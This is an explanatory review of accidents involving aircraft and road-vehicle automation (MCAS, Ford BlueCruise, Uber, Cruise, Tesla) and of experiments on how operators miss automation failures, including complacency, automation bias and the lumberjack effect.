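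The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with his trim switches. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to undo each MCAS movement, and the aircraft dived into the sea about 12 minutes after take-off. The pilots did not know MCAS existed. In HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, the head of Indonesia's investigating committee, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said that neither the flight manual nor the crews' training covered MCAS and that its design and certification were "inadequate".

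The committee found more than one cause. Bellamy (2019) counts 89 findings in its report, including a wrongly aligned sensor, poor reporting by pilots, and flaws in design and oversight by Boeing and the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The reporting mattered because the aircraft had had the same fault the day before. The crew on that earlier flight, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut the stabiliser's electric power and finished the flight but did not record everything that had happened, and the next crew took over an aircraft whose fault nobody had identified.

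The Ethiopian pilots had more information because, after the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines to treat a false activation as a runaway stabiliser and cut the electric power to it. The crew did so, but the stabiliser was already far out of position. The engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was flying very fast, so the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They switched the electric power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. Ethiopia's final report attributed the crash to MCAS and the false sensor data. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's handling of speed and power.

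### Would a better crew or a better machine have been enough?

It is partly conjecture whether improving only the automation, or only the crew's response, would have prevented each accident, because no one can repeat the flight. But some of the reports describe other crews who faced the same fault.

| Flight | What the automation did | Time for the crew | Better machine alone? | Better crew alone? |
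|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Pitched the aircraft down twice on false data | 2 minutes before the first drop | Yes | Only with a procedure that did not yet exist |
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | Idled the engines on false data | About 24 seconds of poorly monitored speed before the stall warning | Probably | Yes |
| Air France 447 | Disconnected when speed data failed | Under 50 seconds before the continuous stall warning | Yes, with probes that did not ice up | Probably |
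| Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 | Pushed the nose down repeatedly on false data | About 4 seconds assumed; flights of about 12 and 6 minutes | Yes | Possibly for Lion Air; disputed for Ethiopian |

The evidence that a better machine would prevent the accident is strongest for Qantas 72. Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory and added a check for oscillating readings, and ATSB was confident that the same type of accident would not happen again. The revised MCAS would also have stayed off on Lion Air 610, because the sensors disagreed by 21 degrees, nearly four times the new limit. However, the pilots would still have had to deal with the false stick shaker and the conflicting speeds.

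The obvious remedy for the Turkish aircraft would be to compare its two altimeters. The Board recommended improving the altimeters and the autothrottle's response to bad data, but any effect on this flight has to be inferred. When two sensors disagree, their readings alone are not enough to determine which is wrong, so the safest automatic response may be to disconnect and alert the pilots. That would probably have been enough on this flight, since the pilots could have set the power themselves. On Air France 447, however, the trouble began when the autopilot disconnected. Shutting down MCAS has little effect because the aircraft rarely needs it, whereas the crew must take over immediately when an autopilot disconnects in cruise.

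The Dutch Safety Board states that the Turkish aircraft would have kept flying if the pilots had carried out the stall recovery correctly as soon as the stick shaker started. The 2004 incidents and the two shortly before the crash suggest that crews usually coped with the altimeter fault, though it may have been easier to notice on their approaches. Other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings at cruising height and kept control, often without completing the checklist. Most crews would therefore probably have saved Air France 447, but nobody can say how many would have failed in the same darkness with the same alarms.

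Differences in how crews perform do not always reflect skill. In December 2008, two months after the Qantas accident, the same kind of data fault occurred on another of the airline's A330s. Its pilots switched off the faulty data after 28 seconds, well within the two minutes that the first crew had. They did better because they had a new procedure from Airbus, written in response to the first accident, and there is no reason to think they were more skilled.

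Opinion is more sharply divided on the 737 MAX flights. Albright (2019), himself a pilot, fears that blaming Boeing's design will obscure the need for better pilot training. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew survived the same fault in the same aircraft without knowing about MCAS, but they had a third pilot to help. The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew the recommended procedure and began it, but still crashed. Better management of engine power might have saved them, as the foreign investigators' objections imply, but that is a lot to expect of two pilots with a vibrating control column, contradictory instruments and a few minutes to act.

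On every flight except the Turkish one, the original fault also gave the crew misleading or distracting information. The Qantas data unit sent the spikes and set off the false warnings. The Air France probe fault removed the automation and the pilots' speed readings at the same time. On the 737 MAX, one false angle reading triggered both MCAS and the stick shaker. These faults made pilot error more likely. The Turkish altimeter fault did too, but because it gave so little sign of trouble that the crew had no reason to look at the throttles.

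These accidents cannot show how often crews rescue a failing machine, because successful rescues seldom leave a record.

### The JetBlue A320 in 2025

A more recent pitch-down is still under investigation. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the preliminary text reproduced in *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025) on NTSB Reports, an independent website that collects records from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

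BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, says that the aircraft's drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The drop probably happened while control was passing between two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. JetBlue's report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, identified the second computer as the source, and the airline replaced it. On this evidence, one automatic system corrected another's error, but the documents do not describe what, if anything, the pilots did during the drop.

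Airbus's preliminary assessment raised a concern about the design of the ELAC software. On 28 November 2025, EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders covering the A320 family, including the smaller A319 and the larger A321. Operators had to replace or modify the affected version, L104, before an aircraft's next flight, although the aircraft could first make a few flights without passengers to reach a place where the work could be done. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, keeps that requirement and allows other approved versions. According to the directive, an unintended elevator movement could, in the worst case, overstress the aircraft's structure.

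Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* also quotes Airbus as saying that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. Particles from space can disturb computer chips, and the ATSB had considered this as a possible trigger on Qantas 72 but did not find enough evidence to decide. Neither the NTSB's preliminary text nor EASA's 2026 directive mentions radiation. The directive calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and the NTSB's text gives no probable cause.

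## Accident investigations on the road

Car crash investigators usually have less data than aviation investigators. American rules do not require a car to record whether automation was steering it. The recordings that exist may cover only the last few seconds, although the whole emergency may last no longer than that.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two American crashes in unusual detail. Both cars were using partial driving automation (SAE Level 2), which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. Ford's version, BlueCruise, has a hands-free mode that works at up to 80 mph on selected motorways and uses a camera to check that the driver is looking ahead.

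### The BlueCruise crashes of 2024

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving home to Houston through San Antonio, Texas, in a Ford Mustang Mach-E. He was doing about 75 mph, five above the speed limit. A Honda was stopped in his lane with its driver inside. The NTSB could not determine why, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The Ford hit it without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

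Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another Mach-E was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help its driver. The Ford hit the Hyundai, again without braking or swerving, and killed both men. The NTSB estimates that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08.

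Each Ford had several safeguards against this kind of collision.

| Safeguard | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control that slows for traffic | Did not slow, as designed above 65 mph | Did not slow, as designed above 65 mph |
| Automatic emergency braking | Did not activate; most sensor data missing | Did not activate; too little confidence in what it detected |
| Collision warning | No sign that it activated | Requested in the last 0.2 seconds |
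| Driver monitoring system | Two alerts, the last 8 seconds before impact; then rated the driver attentive | One alert, 26 seconds before impact; then rated the driver attentive |
| Driver | Looking mostly at the navigation screen | Drunk and probably looking at her phone |

### Why the cars did not brake

The Mach-E's cruise control holds a set speed and slows behind slower traffic. Above 65 mph, it does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this cut-off to limit false alarms. At high speed the car has to react to objects further away, and at long range its sensors are more likely to mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car. Braking suddenly for a false alarm would endanger the traffic behind.

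That may be a reasonable choice for a driver who is watching the road, but BlueCruise uses the same cruise control and allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, a driver can take his hands off the wheel of a car that will not slow for a stationary vehicle unless its emergency braking activates. Both Fords were travelling in that range. The limit on the San Antonio road was 70, so a driver there could be in that range without speeding. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the cut-off.

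Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent and the driver has not responded enough, had no such speed limit for vehicles ahead. The Mach-E combines radar and camera data and gives each detection a confidence score from 0 to 5. Only a score of 5 triggers braking. Radar detects moving objects well but has trouble distinguishing a stopped car from a bridge, so the camera has to help confirm the threat, which is harder at night.

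Two seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the car's system was tracking a moving vehicle, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. For about a second after that, the system reported nothing in the lane, although a camera image taken one second before impact shows one of the stopped cars, also a Hyundai, about 30 metres away. At 0.4 seconds before impact, the system registered a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence score of zero. Even full braking from that moment would have reduced the car's speed by less than 10 mph.

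Ford said it would not expect the current generation of these systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at such speeds at night. This limitation results from the high alarm threshold described earlier. A new federal standard, which takes effect for most new cars in September 2029, will require emergency braking to prevent such collisions at up to 62 mph, including in the dark, and at least to activate at up to 90 mph.

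Speed also mattered in Philadelphia because the cruise control's cut-off would not have applied at 45 mph, and the NTSB concluded that the warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help at that speed. The Mach-E has a feature that reads speed limit signs and adjusts the cruising speed, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it or set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that the feature was off because it would have held the car to 65 mph at most.

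That inference assumes the camera had read the signs at the roadworks. The car's map still showed the old limit of 55 mph, which would have permitted 75 mph with the 20 mph allowance. The car did not record whether the feature was on or which limit it was using, so the data cannot show whether the inference is correct. In either case, Ford's design let a hands-free car drive through roadworks at 27 mph over the limit.

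### How both drivers passed as attentive

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and alerts meant to detect and correct inattention. In the Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look back at the road, the alerts become more urgent, and the car eventually brakes.

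The weakness was in the words "without a break". A glance at the road lasting only 0.2 seconds usually reset the timer. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at these places in turn:

1. the navigation screen for 1.4 seconds
2. the road for 0.4 seconds
3. the screen for 1.6 seconds
4. the road for 0.4 seconds
5. the screen for 1.0 second
6. the road for 0.2 seconds

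He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but no single glance at it came near the five-second limit. The system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, look back at the road for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole journey without triggering an alert. That driver would spend 96% of the time looking away and, at 75 mph, would cover about 160 metres between glances at the road.

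The two alerts this driver did receive show that he had also looked away for longer periods. With the last five seconds included, he looked away for at least 14 of the last 34 seconds. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has a stricter test. It expects a warning once a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. None of the driver's last three glances at the road would have reset it.

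In Philadelphia, the system recorded that the driver was looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But an image from its camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her left hand holding a dark object with curved edges near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB thinks it was probably a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators never had access to the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app.

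To test whether the system would have detected a driver looking at a phone, investigators put another driver in a Mach-E, matched the position of the seat, wheel and driver's arms, and asked him to look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. Whether he held the phone upright or sideways, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera sits below the phone and points at the driver's face, so it could not detect that the phone was in the way. When he looked at a spot on the dashboard just below the windscreen, the system correctly recorded that his eyes were off the road.

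### The link between the two failures

BlueCruise did not protect drivers in every situation, and it made them less likely to notice when they were unprotected. Because the car did the steering, a driver could look away for several seconds without drifting out of the lane. The monitoring system counted short glances at the road, or a stare at a phone, as evidence that the driver was supervising. Both weaknesses would eventually be exposed together when a car using BlueCruise approached a stopped vehicle.

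The rarity of stopped vehicles on motorways contributed to both failures. It was behind Ford's concern about false alarms. Drivers on an empty motorway also do not expect a stopped vehicle, and they have less reason to look for one after every uneventful trip. The car and its driver are therefore prone to dependent failures.

It is less certain how much of the inattention BlueCruise caused. People also look at screens, use phones and drive drunk in cars without automation. The NTSB cites road studies in which drivers looked away for longer and handled devices more often when partial automation was on. It also notes that the San Antonio driver had bought his car new, had driven it for more than 11,000 miles and understood the system. The evidence that BlueCruise caused the inattention is weaker for the Philadelphia driver, because the NTSB could not establish how much she had used the system,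 and alcohol alone might explain why she did not respond.

The NTSB found that the San Antonio crash probably happened because the driver failed to respond while distracted, probably by the navigation system. It attributed the distraction to his overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. It listed the automation's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor, along with the Honda's position in the road, which may have been due to its driver's impairment.

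In Philadelphia, it again named the driver's failure to respond, this time because of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. It listed her speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise as contributing factors. Newsday reports that prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case still had no trial date in March 2026.

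Skores's article *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* quotes Ford as saying that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is consistent with the findings if failure means a broken part, but the automation did not do what the drivers needed, and the NTSB found shortcomings in its design. The NTSB asked Ford to make new cars warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and limit speeding more strictly. Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously.

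The NTSB also credited Ford with improving on earlier systems from other companies by restricting hands-free driving to selected motorways and monitoring the driver's eyes. Some of those earlier systems only checked for pressure on the steering wheel.

### Tempe: software that waited for its driver

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving software, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

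The NTSB's investigation, completed in 2019, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

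The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting. Uber intended the delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and to give the software time to check the hazard or the employee time to take over. After the delay, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, 0.2 seconds before hitting her.

The employee had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it. Uber had relied on her to cover the delay, but it had made her job harder to do well. Some months earlier it had stopped sending a second employee in each car, and it seldom checked the recordings of its test drivers. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17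 of 20 variations.

Uber and Ford both reduced false alarms by leaving some hazards to the person at the wheel. In Tempe, too, the Uber employee at the wheel had spent many uneventful hours watching a car drive itself. The NTSB named the employee's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

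### San Francisco: nobody in the car

Removing the driver eliminates driver inattention, but it also removes someone who might notice an unusual failure. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

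Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the taxi's side. The taxi therefore moved out of traffic, which is usually sensible after a minor side impact but was wrong in this case. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but did not keep track of them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and not driven on without checking.

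Cruise closed one gap in the software of its 950 cars by making them stay where they were after a crash like this one. A human driver might have handled the situation without a specific rule, although the first driver's behaviour shows that people do not always stop either.

California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

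### Katy: an override that nobody has explained

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, crashed through the brick wall of a house and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which despite its name is partial automation. The NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found from the car's data that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

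The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026). His account is compatible with the data, since he could have turned the system on and then overridden it. It is less clear why he pressed the accelerator. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that he said he turned on the system while changing the music and then passed out. Nobody pressed the brake in the final minutes. A Tesla executive said that the accelerator was still down after the crash, which would fit an unconscious driver, but also one who panicked or mistook the accelerator for the brake.

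Each explanation would suggest a different remedy. If the driver lost consciousness, the problem is that the car responds to the accelerator even when the person pressing it cannot drive. If he pressed the wrong pedal, it was a slip, like those of the B-17 pilots, and software might catch it by checking whether full power makes sense on a street that ends at a junction. If he meant to accelerate, neither description fits. Designers usually let the driver override the automation because the automation may be wrong, but in Katy the override removed whatever protection the software might have given.

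The NTSB had only described the override and was still investigating every aspect of the crash, but The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* stated that the agency had found the driver, not the software, to be the cause. The local news site Covering Katy wrote that the preliminary report independently corroborated Tesla's earlier announcement. The NTSB is independent of Tesla, but its finding about the pedal came from the same car's electronic data, so the two statements are not separate pieces of evidence.

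Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the preliminary report came out. Avila's family is suing the driver and Tesla. According to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*, the final report is due 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, so mid-2027 at the earliest.

### What accident investigations can establish

Investigations of accidents at sea, in the air and on the road are most reliable when they establish the sequence of events and the mechanism behind it. Investigators traced how the Royal Majesty's autopilot came to accept estimated positions, how two consecutive false readings got past the Qantas aircraft's checks, and how a 0.2-second glance reset Ford's timer. They can often confirm a mechanism by testing it, and a single case is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. The phone test in the Mach-E would have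 given the same result without the crash, and it reveals a weakness in every car with the same camera and software.

Judging what people should have done is harder, because investigators already know where the danger was. The NTSB concluded that both Ford drivers had enough time to see the stopped vehicles and at least begin to avoid them. The evidence for this is good in San Antonio, where a driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes and missed the Honda. In Philadelphia the evidence is mixed. The driver of the Genesis avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road, and nobody knows when her car stopped blocking the Ford driver's view.

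Hindsight can also affect conclusions about a driver's state of mind. In some earlier crashes, the NTSB inferred that drivers had disengaged from driving from their failure to respond to an obvious hazard. This reasoning is circular because it uses the crash as evidence of its own cause. Recordings of where a driver was looking are better evidence because they do not depend on the outcome, but in the Philadelphia crash, the recordings taken at face value showed that the driver was attentive.

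Missing data can bias an investigation as well as limit it. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded what the car's sensors detected saved nothing. Ford suggested a loss of power, although the car's hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived. The module that tracked the driver's eyes worked, so the NTSB could describe his inattention in fifths of a second. Without the sensor data, however, it could not say whether the car had detected the Honda. Car makers decide most of what their automation records, so they influence which failures investigators can see.

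The wording of a probable cause affects who gets the blame. The NTSB usually puts one failure first and lists others as contributing. In San Antonio, Philadelphia and Tempe, it put the driver's failure first. From the same facts, it could have written that the San Antonio crash happened because Ford offered hands-free driving at speeds where the cruise control did not respond to stopped vehicles, and listed the driver's inattention as contributing. By contrast, Australia's investigators attributed the Qantas 72 accident to a software limitation combined with a rare fault, without ranking the two.

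The ranking of causes does not determine what the NTSB wants changed. It addressed all six of its new recommendations after the BlueCruise crashes to Ford or the federal government, and none to drivers. But headlines tend to repeat the first cause listed. The NTSB's own press release (NTSB, 2026) had "automation overreliance" in its headline, a phrase that describes the drivers' behaviour, and mentioned the problems with Ford's design only in the text.

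Investigators also see an unrepresentative sample of crashes. The NTSB learned of the Philadelphia crash because a state police officer happened to ask one of its investigators whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. Without these chance discoveries, the Philadelphia crash might have been recorded as simple drunk driving and the San Antonio crash as a distracted driver hitting a stopped car.

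Manufacturers must report serious crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, but only those they know about. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data that the cars transmitted, while Ford had not designed its data collection to detect them. The difference between their totals therefore partly reflects how well each company detects crashes. The NTSB concluded that the number of reported crashes is probably well below the true number.

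Even a complete set of crash reports would not show how often people and automation fail together. Suppose investigators have files on ten crashes in which the automation failed and the driver did not notice. There might have been 20 failures, of which drivers caught half, or 10,000, of which they caught all but ten. The files would be the same, although supervision works badly in the first case and extremely well in the second. Nobody opens an investigation when a car brakes for a stopped vehicle while its driver is looking at a phone, so the files also omit driver errors that the automation caught.

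## Experiments on noticing that automation has failed

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters decide when the automation fails, so they can measure *m*, the earlier model's probability that an operator misses a failure. However, most participants have been students at desktop computers, and their automation failed far more often than an autopilot does.

### Steady automation and a busy operator

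*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunction that the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

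People who had other work to do were substantially worse at detecting automation failures after about 20 minutes if the automation's reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so the failures were not hard to see. High reliability cannot fully explain the missed failures, because the constant condition included automation that was always poor. Perhaps people remember to check automation when its reliability keeps changing.

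Some people are more prone to this than others. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a later experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, in which 40 students did similar tasks in two 40-minute sessions. Students whose questionnaire answers suggested a greater potential for complacency were worse at both monitoring the automation and tracking, so they had not simply moved their effort from one task to the other.

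### Missed events and wrong instructions

An operator makes an omission error by missing an event that the automation failed to announce, and a commission error by following an automated instruction that is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions to people who did the task without one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

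Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

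| Average result per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Does not apply |
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without the aid missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed its six wrong instructions 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of these people followed all six.

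In the 1999 paper, people with the aid did better over all 100 events than people without it. The abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. The aid would have done more harm than good if the errors people made because of it had been nearly twice as serious as the errors it prevented. In a cockpit they might be far more serious than that, or less, depending on what the aid monitors.

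On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. The more often they thought it gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors they made, while those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more. They answered these questions after the session, so their experience of the aid may have shaped their answers. Research with military aviators found that self-reported trust was not enough to predict how people used automation, and that a heavier mental workload made them more likely to comply with it.

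Skitka tested whether a second person would help by having 144 students work alone or in pairs on a shorter version of the task. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%, and pairs did no better than individuals. If two people had each missed 31% independently, a pair would have missed only about 10%. The second person also had to solve multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties, so both members of a pair were busy at the same time. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference either. Telling people about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but not the number of events they missed.

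### Professional pilots

Students might follow a computer because they know so little about the task. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues therefore tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerized cockpits. Automation events in the simulator gave the pilots chances to make both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message, breaking a rule they had stated themselves. They knew what to check, so teaching them the rule again would probably not have helped.

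Experience does not reliably protect pilots either. In later work by the same group, experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors, possibly because they had seen the automation work correctly on many more flights.

Gawron also reports experiments by Victor Riley, who let people choose whether to use an automatic system that sorted letters from numbers while they kept a marker on target. Only 35% of students used the system under normal conditions and 50% when they were busy, but the proportion did not fall after the automation failed. A third of the pilots Riley tested kept using it the whole time it was failing. These results do not show whether the pilots overlooked the failure or noticed it and left the automation on.

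### Why people look less at what rarely fails

The usual explanation for missed failures is that the operator's attention is elsewhere. A person can look closely at only one display at a time, and tends to look where something is likely to change or needs a response. If the automation has been handling the gauges without trouble, the operator has little reason to look at them, while the target he is tracking needs constant correction. This explains why Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency only when people had other tasks, and why it took time to appear.

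Reports from working pilots support these findings. Gawron writes that Jones and Endsley studied 143 incidents, reported between January 1986 and May 1992, in which crews had lost track of their situation. The main problem was failure to monitor, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task.

Attention explains commission errors less well, because a wrong instruction draws attention to the gauge it concerns. Skitka considered whether people act on the instruction without looking at the gauge, or look at it and believe the computer instead. A more visible gauge would help only in the first case.

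#### When looking less makes sense

Looking at reliable automation less often can be a sensible use of time. Suppose that each look costs an operator *c* in time taken from other work, that failures happen at an average rate *r*, and that a failure costs *h* for every hour it goes unnoticed. If he looks every *t* hours, a failure waits *t*/2 hours on average before he sees it. The total cost per hour is:

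*c*/*t* + *rht*/2

This is lowest when *t* = √(2*c*/*rh*). If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between looks becomes ten times longer. Each failure then goes unnoticed for ten times as long, but there are only a hundredth as many, so the total time with an unnoticed failure falls to a tenth. In an experiment that measured only how quickly operators noticed failures, an operator who looked at the best interval would seem complacent.

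By the same formula, officers should still check equipment that rarely fails. As rough figures for the Royal Majesty, a look at the Loran-C receiver might cost a dollar of an officer's time, the GPS might fail unnoticed once in 50,000 hours, and each unnoticed hour might cost $200,000 on average (about $7 million spread over 33 hours). The best interval between checks would then be about 42 minutes. The officers went for more than a day without effectively comparing the GPS with the Loran-C.

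An aid's silence is evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a gauge needs attention, and the aid announces 94% of such events and never gives a false alarm. Its silence then lowers the chance to about 0.7%. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that terms such as "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people miss things when they use an alerting system. Managers then tend to respond with more training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

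To show complacency in the strict sense, an experimenter must work out how often participants should have looked and show that they looked less often. A comparison between two kinds of automation does not provide this standard. But Skitka's students do not seem to have made the best use of their time. A glance at the gauge would have exposed a wrong instruction, and students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, so any attention they saved did not improve their tracking. However, they were taking part for course credit, and their mistakes had no serious consequences.

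### The lumberjack effect

The calculation above predicts that operators will be slower to notice failures when automation is more reliable. The lumberjack effect extends this prediction to automation that does more of the work. Its name comes from the observation that taller trees fall further.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it had more authority over a task or covered later stages of the work. The stages are, in order, gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

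For each experiment, a rank correlation was calculated between the degree of automation and each result. A value of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with every increase.

| Result | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance on that task after the automation stops | −0.34 |
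| Performance on other tasks while the automation works | +0.29 |
| Performance on other tasks after the automation stops | 0 |
| Workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

People seemed most likely to lose situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, when a system chose an action for them rather than only helping them interpret information. An alarm that identifies a steering fault would only help with interpretation, whereas a system that also selects the remedy would be choosing the action.

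The benefits of working automation are better established than the losses when it fails. Only nine of the experiments contributed to the result for performance after the automation stopped. The statistical tests were also one-tailed, so they could detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Under the more usual two-tailed test, neither the loss of performance nor the loss of situation awareness would have reached the conventional 5% threshold. The analysis also used a rank correlation, which measures how consistently performance fell but not by how much.

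The measure of performance after a stop covered complete breakdowns, in which people had to do the automation's job by hand, so the result may not apply to hidden faults such as a drifting compass.

### A test with nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that results from simple laboratory tasks could predict performance in complex work, because they believed that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. In 2020 they published a test in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight crews of three licensed operators worked with four degrees of automation, which differed in how much of the operating procedure the automation carried out for them.

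In each scenario, the crew first spent about half an hour testing a pressure relief system, and one valve stuck open. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then activated the system, and an automatic reactor shutdown later activated it again. Each time, the crew had to close a second valve, the block valve, to stop the plant from losing coolant. The automation could not do this because the stuck valve prevented it from reaching the next step of the procedure.

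The degree of automation had no statistically significant effect on how quickly or how well the crews performed. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators reported that as the automation did more, cooperation with it got worse and they felt more out of the loop.

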